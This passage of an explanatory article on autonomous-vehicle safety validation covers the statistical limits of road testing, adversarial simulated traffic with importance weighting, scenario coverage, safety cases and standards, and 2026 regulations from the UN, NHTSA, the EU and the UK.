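Encounters may also not be independent. Suppose the 170 encounters with an unusual kind of roadworks come from only ten sites, and the cars pass each site 17 times. If a car that gets through a site once will always get through it, the record contains only ten independent trials, and the limit rises to 26 per cent. Waymo's thirteen entries into closed freeway lanes happened on just three days, which suggests that failures cluster in the same way.

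The RAND calculation also leaves out everything engineers knew about the car before it drove. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to the same mailing list in December 2025, a researcher called this unrealistic because nobody would develop a vehicle without many precautions. The researcher's group instead calculates how much driving adds to engineers' existing confidence, and finds that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on confidence before it.

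For rare situations, most of the confidence in a policy has to come from evidence other than driving. Suppose engineers think a policy fails in a given situation either once in 1,000 times or once in five. If they start out 50 per cent confident that the lower rate is right, three encounters without a failure raise their confidence only to 66 per cent. If they start at 90 per cent, it rises to 95. After 170 encounters without a failure, their confidence is close to 100 per cent from either starting point.

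### More evidence from each mile

Most test miles are uneventful, so testers can learn faster by making dangerous moments more common and then correcting the results for their higher frequency. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to train simulated traffic to create such moments more often.

Most of the simulated cars drive as people do in recordings. The software continually estimates how close the situation is to a crash. When the risk is high enough, a neural network sets the probability that the most threatening nearby vehicle makes a dangerous move, such as cutting in, while the others keep driving normally. The group had already tried such occasional dangerous moves in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues,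 2021), but chose them with hand-designed rules.

The network learns when to use these moves by reinforcement learning. It is rewarded for a precise estimate of the crash rate, because rewarding it for causing as many crashes as possible could concentrate the tests on one easy way to crash. To overcome the curse of rarity, the researchers trained it only on critical moments, which meant skipping more than 99 per cent of the simulated time steps in their basic motorway experiment.

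A crash in this traffic counts for less than a crash in ordinary traffic. If P(x) is the probability that ordinary traffic would produce the events of test x, and q(x) is their probability in the altered traffic, the estimated crash rate over n tests is

$$\hat P(\text{crash})=\frac1n\sum_{\text{crashes}}\frac{P(x)}{q(x)}$$

Suppose a driver cuts in dangerously in one out of 10,000 tests in ordinary traffic, but in one out of ten in the altered traffic. Cut-ins are 1,000 times as common in the altered traffic, so each crash that follows one counts as one thousandth of a crash. If 1,000 tests produce 100 cut-ins and 20 crashes, the estimated rate for ordinary traffic is 20/1,000 × 1/1,000, or about one such crash in 50,000 tests. A tester who ran only 1,000 tests in ordinary traffic would probably see none.

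In simulated drives of 400 metres on a two-lane motorway, the altered traffic caused a crash in about three tests per 1,000, against about 1.6 per ten million in ordinary traffic. After weighting, the crash rate from the altered traffic agreed with the ordinary rate within the precision of the tests. To estimate the rate to within 30 per cent, the researchers needed an average of 91,000 tests in altered traffic instead of 190 million in ordinary traffic, so the method was about 2,100 times as fast. For drives of 25 kilometres, it was about 940 times as fast.

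The researchers also put a real car, a Lincoln running Autoware, on two test tracks and surrounded it with virtual traffic. Reaching the same precision took 156 tests on a motorway track and 117 on an urban one. Feng and colleagues estimate that ordinary traffic would have required 25 million and 21 million tests, more than 100,000 times as many, although nobody could run that many on a track to check. Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* gives the saving as a factor of one thousand in its headline and as 99.99 per cent, a factor of ten thousand, in its text. Both factors fall within the range in Feng and colleagues' paper.

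The speed-up applies only to dangers that the simulator contains. If q(x) is zero for some event, the tests will never include it, and weighting can't correct for the omission. The weights also depend on knowing how common each event is. If engineers think a dangerous cut-in is one-tenth as common as it is, they will underestimate the crashes it causes by a factor of ten.

Feng and colleagues focused on two of the six layers engineers use to describe a driving scene, the moving objects and the shape of the road. They left out weather and temporary changes such as roadworks, though they think the method could cover these with enough data. The method can measure how a car copes with reckless drivers far faster than road testing can, but in its current form it would not have revealed how Waymo's cars respond to floodwater or cones.

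Even within the simulator, flawed training can make the estimate wrong. In one version, the altered traffic caused more and more crashes as training went on, but the estimated crash rate was too low.

### Lists of scenarios

*A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) describes scenario-based testing as evaluating a vehicle on representative and dangerous situations instead of only on total mileage. Engineers start with a general description, such as "a car cuts in", then list what can vary, such as its speed, the gap and road conditions. Each combination of values is a test. Coverage is the share of the listed situations, or of their possible variations, that the tests include.

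Testing every variation is rarely possible, since ten features with ten possible values each give ten billion combinations. A few hundred well-chosen tests can include every pair of values. That is enough to expose a failure that occurs only when wet asphalt and low sun combine, but the tests may miss one that also requires a worn lane marking. Liu and Feng add that many existing methods can handle only short stretches of driving with few moving objects.

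Coverage of 100 per cent means only that the tests include every situation on the engineers' list. Engineers build that list from recordings, crash reports and their own imagination, so it can omit situations found in none of these. Other companies' failures can fill some of the gaps. In July 2026, NHTSA wrote to developers about driverless cars that had driven into emergency scenes or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). A developer whose own cars had never encountered a flare could then add flares to its tests.

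An outside tester can also devise situations and keep them secret from the developer. If a policy passed 300 of these, chosen independently, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 1 per cent on its failure rate in the kinds of situation this tester devises. Passing them would be more direct evidence of generalisation than passing another 300 variations on a familiar scenario. But the tester can't think of everything either, and the tests are no longer new once the developer has seen them.

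### Safety cases and unknown hazards

No single method covers everything, so developers combine their evidence in a safety case. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, describes this as a structured argument that a vehicle is safe enough to go on the market. The argument breaks a broad claim into smaller ones that evidence can support. For example, the claim that a car is safe at roadworks might rest on the claims that it detects closures, stays out of closed lanes and stops if it is unsure. A reviewer can then ask whether the evidence for detection includes closures without a sign.

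Two standards deal with hazards that nobody has listed yet. ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers cases in which every part of a vehicle works as designed but the design is not good enough. A camera that cannot distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky is an example. The standard sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous:

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
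|---|---|---|
| Known | Redesign the system or restrict its use | Confirm by testing |
| Unknown | Search for these, so that they become known | No action needed |

Developers cannot show that the unknown hazardous group is empty, so they have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptably low and keep looking for hazards once the vehicles are in use. That argument usually depends partly on how long testers have searched without finding anything new, so the limits of the rule of three apply here too.

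UL 4600, which the American standards body UL first published in 2020, is a standard for safety cases. Philip Koopman, who made the heavy-tail argument, led the writing of it. It lists topics that a safety case must address and calls for independent assessment, but it sets no pass mark for driving. It also calls for measurements that test the case's assumptions after the cars are on the road. For example, if a safety case assumes that the cars miss at most one closure in 10,000, and they miss three in 5,000, part of the argument is wrong even if no car has crashed.

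A safety case can still go wrong if its writers set out to confirm what they already believe. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and 14 people died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the safety case had missed the danger, and that the work had been undermined by a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway. A safety case for a learned policy could go wrong in the same way, because a low average crash rate makes it easy to assume that the remaining hazards are minor.

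### What regulators require

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted the first international regulations for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). One is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale. The other, a global technical regulation, also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Under the global regulation, manufacturers must have a system for managing safety, produce a safety case, monitor the vehicles in service, and run tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, *ADS* (2026).

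According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Japanese co-chair of the group that drafted the two texts said in March that they depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests. This approach allows for hazards that no fixed test would include, but how well it works depends heavily on how hard the authorities question the manufacturer's argument. Guidance for those authorities was still being revised in September.

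The type-approval text is not yet in force. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the text will take effect at the end of January 2027 as UN Regulation No. 185. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the motoring federation FIA calls the rules a beginning and not a definitive validation of the technology.

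The United States has no federal performance standard for how a driverless car drives. In July 2026, NHTSA backed a three-year, $5 million consortium to gather data for the first such standard, according to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026). NHTSA also exempted Zoox's driverless taxi from parts of eight standards, including those for wipers, mirrors and brakes. The exemption does not certify Zoox's driving policy, but its conditions let NHTSA authorise operations in stages as the technology matures.

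A month earlier, NHTSA had withdrawn its plan for a voluntary programme to evaluate automated vehicles, as Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports. The transport secretary has since asked Congress to make safety management systems mandatory. The agency's most recent steps were a proposal in October on lights for automated vehicles and a workshop in early December on exemptions and guidance, according to Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026). For now, federal regulators mostly act after a failure, through investigations and recalls, while states such as California decide whether driverless cars may operate on their roads.

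The European Union has had its own rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. As adopted, they covered up to 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. They require a safety management system, an assessment of the safety concept, tests, and reports on vehicles in service. They also include a suggested target of no more than one death per ten million hours of operation. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to run for 30 million hours without a death to demonstrate this, which is 750 million miles at 25 mph. No manufacturer could do that much test driving before a launch. The European Commission (2025) explains that EU vehicle approval incorporates UN regulations of this kind, so Regulation No. 185 could become part of EU law in this way.

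The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for safety principles that aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent" human drivers, which is a higher standard than the average driver. Assessors can also apply this standard where crash statistics are missing. For example, they can ask whether a careful and competent driver would have entered floodwater, even if no car in the fleet has met a flood before.
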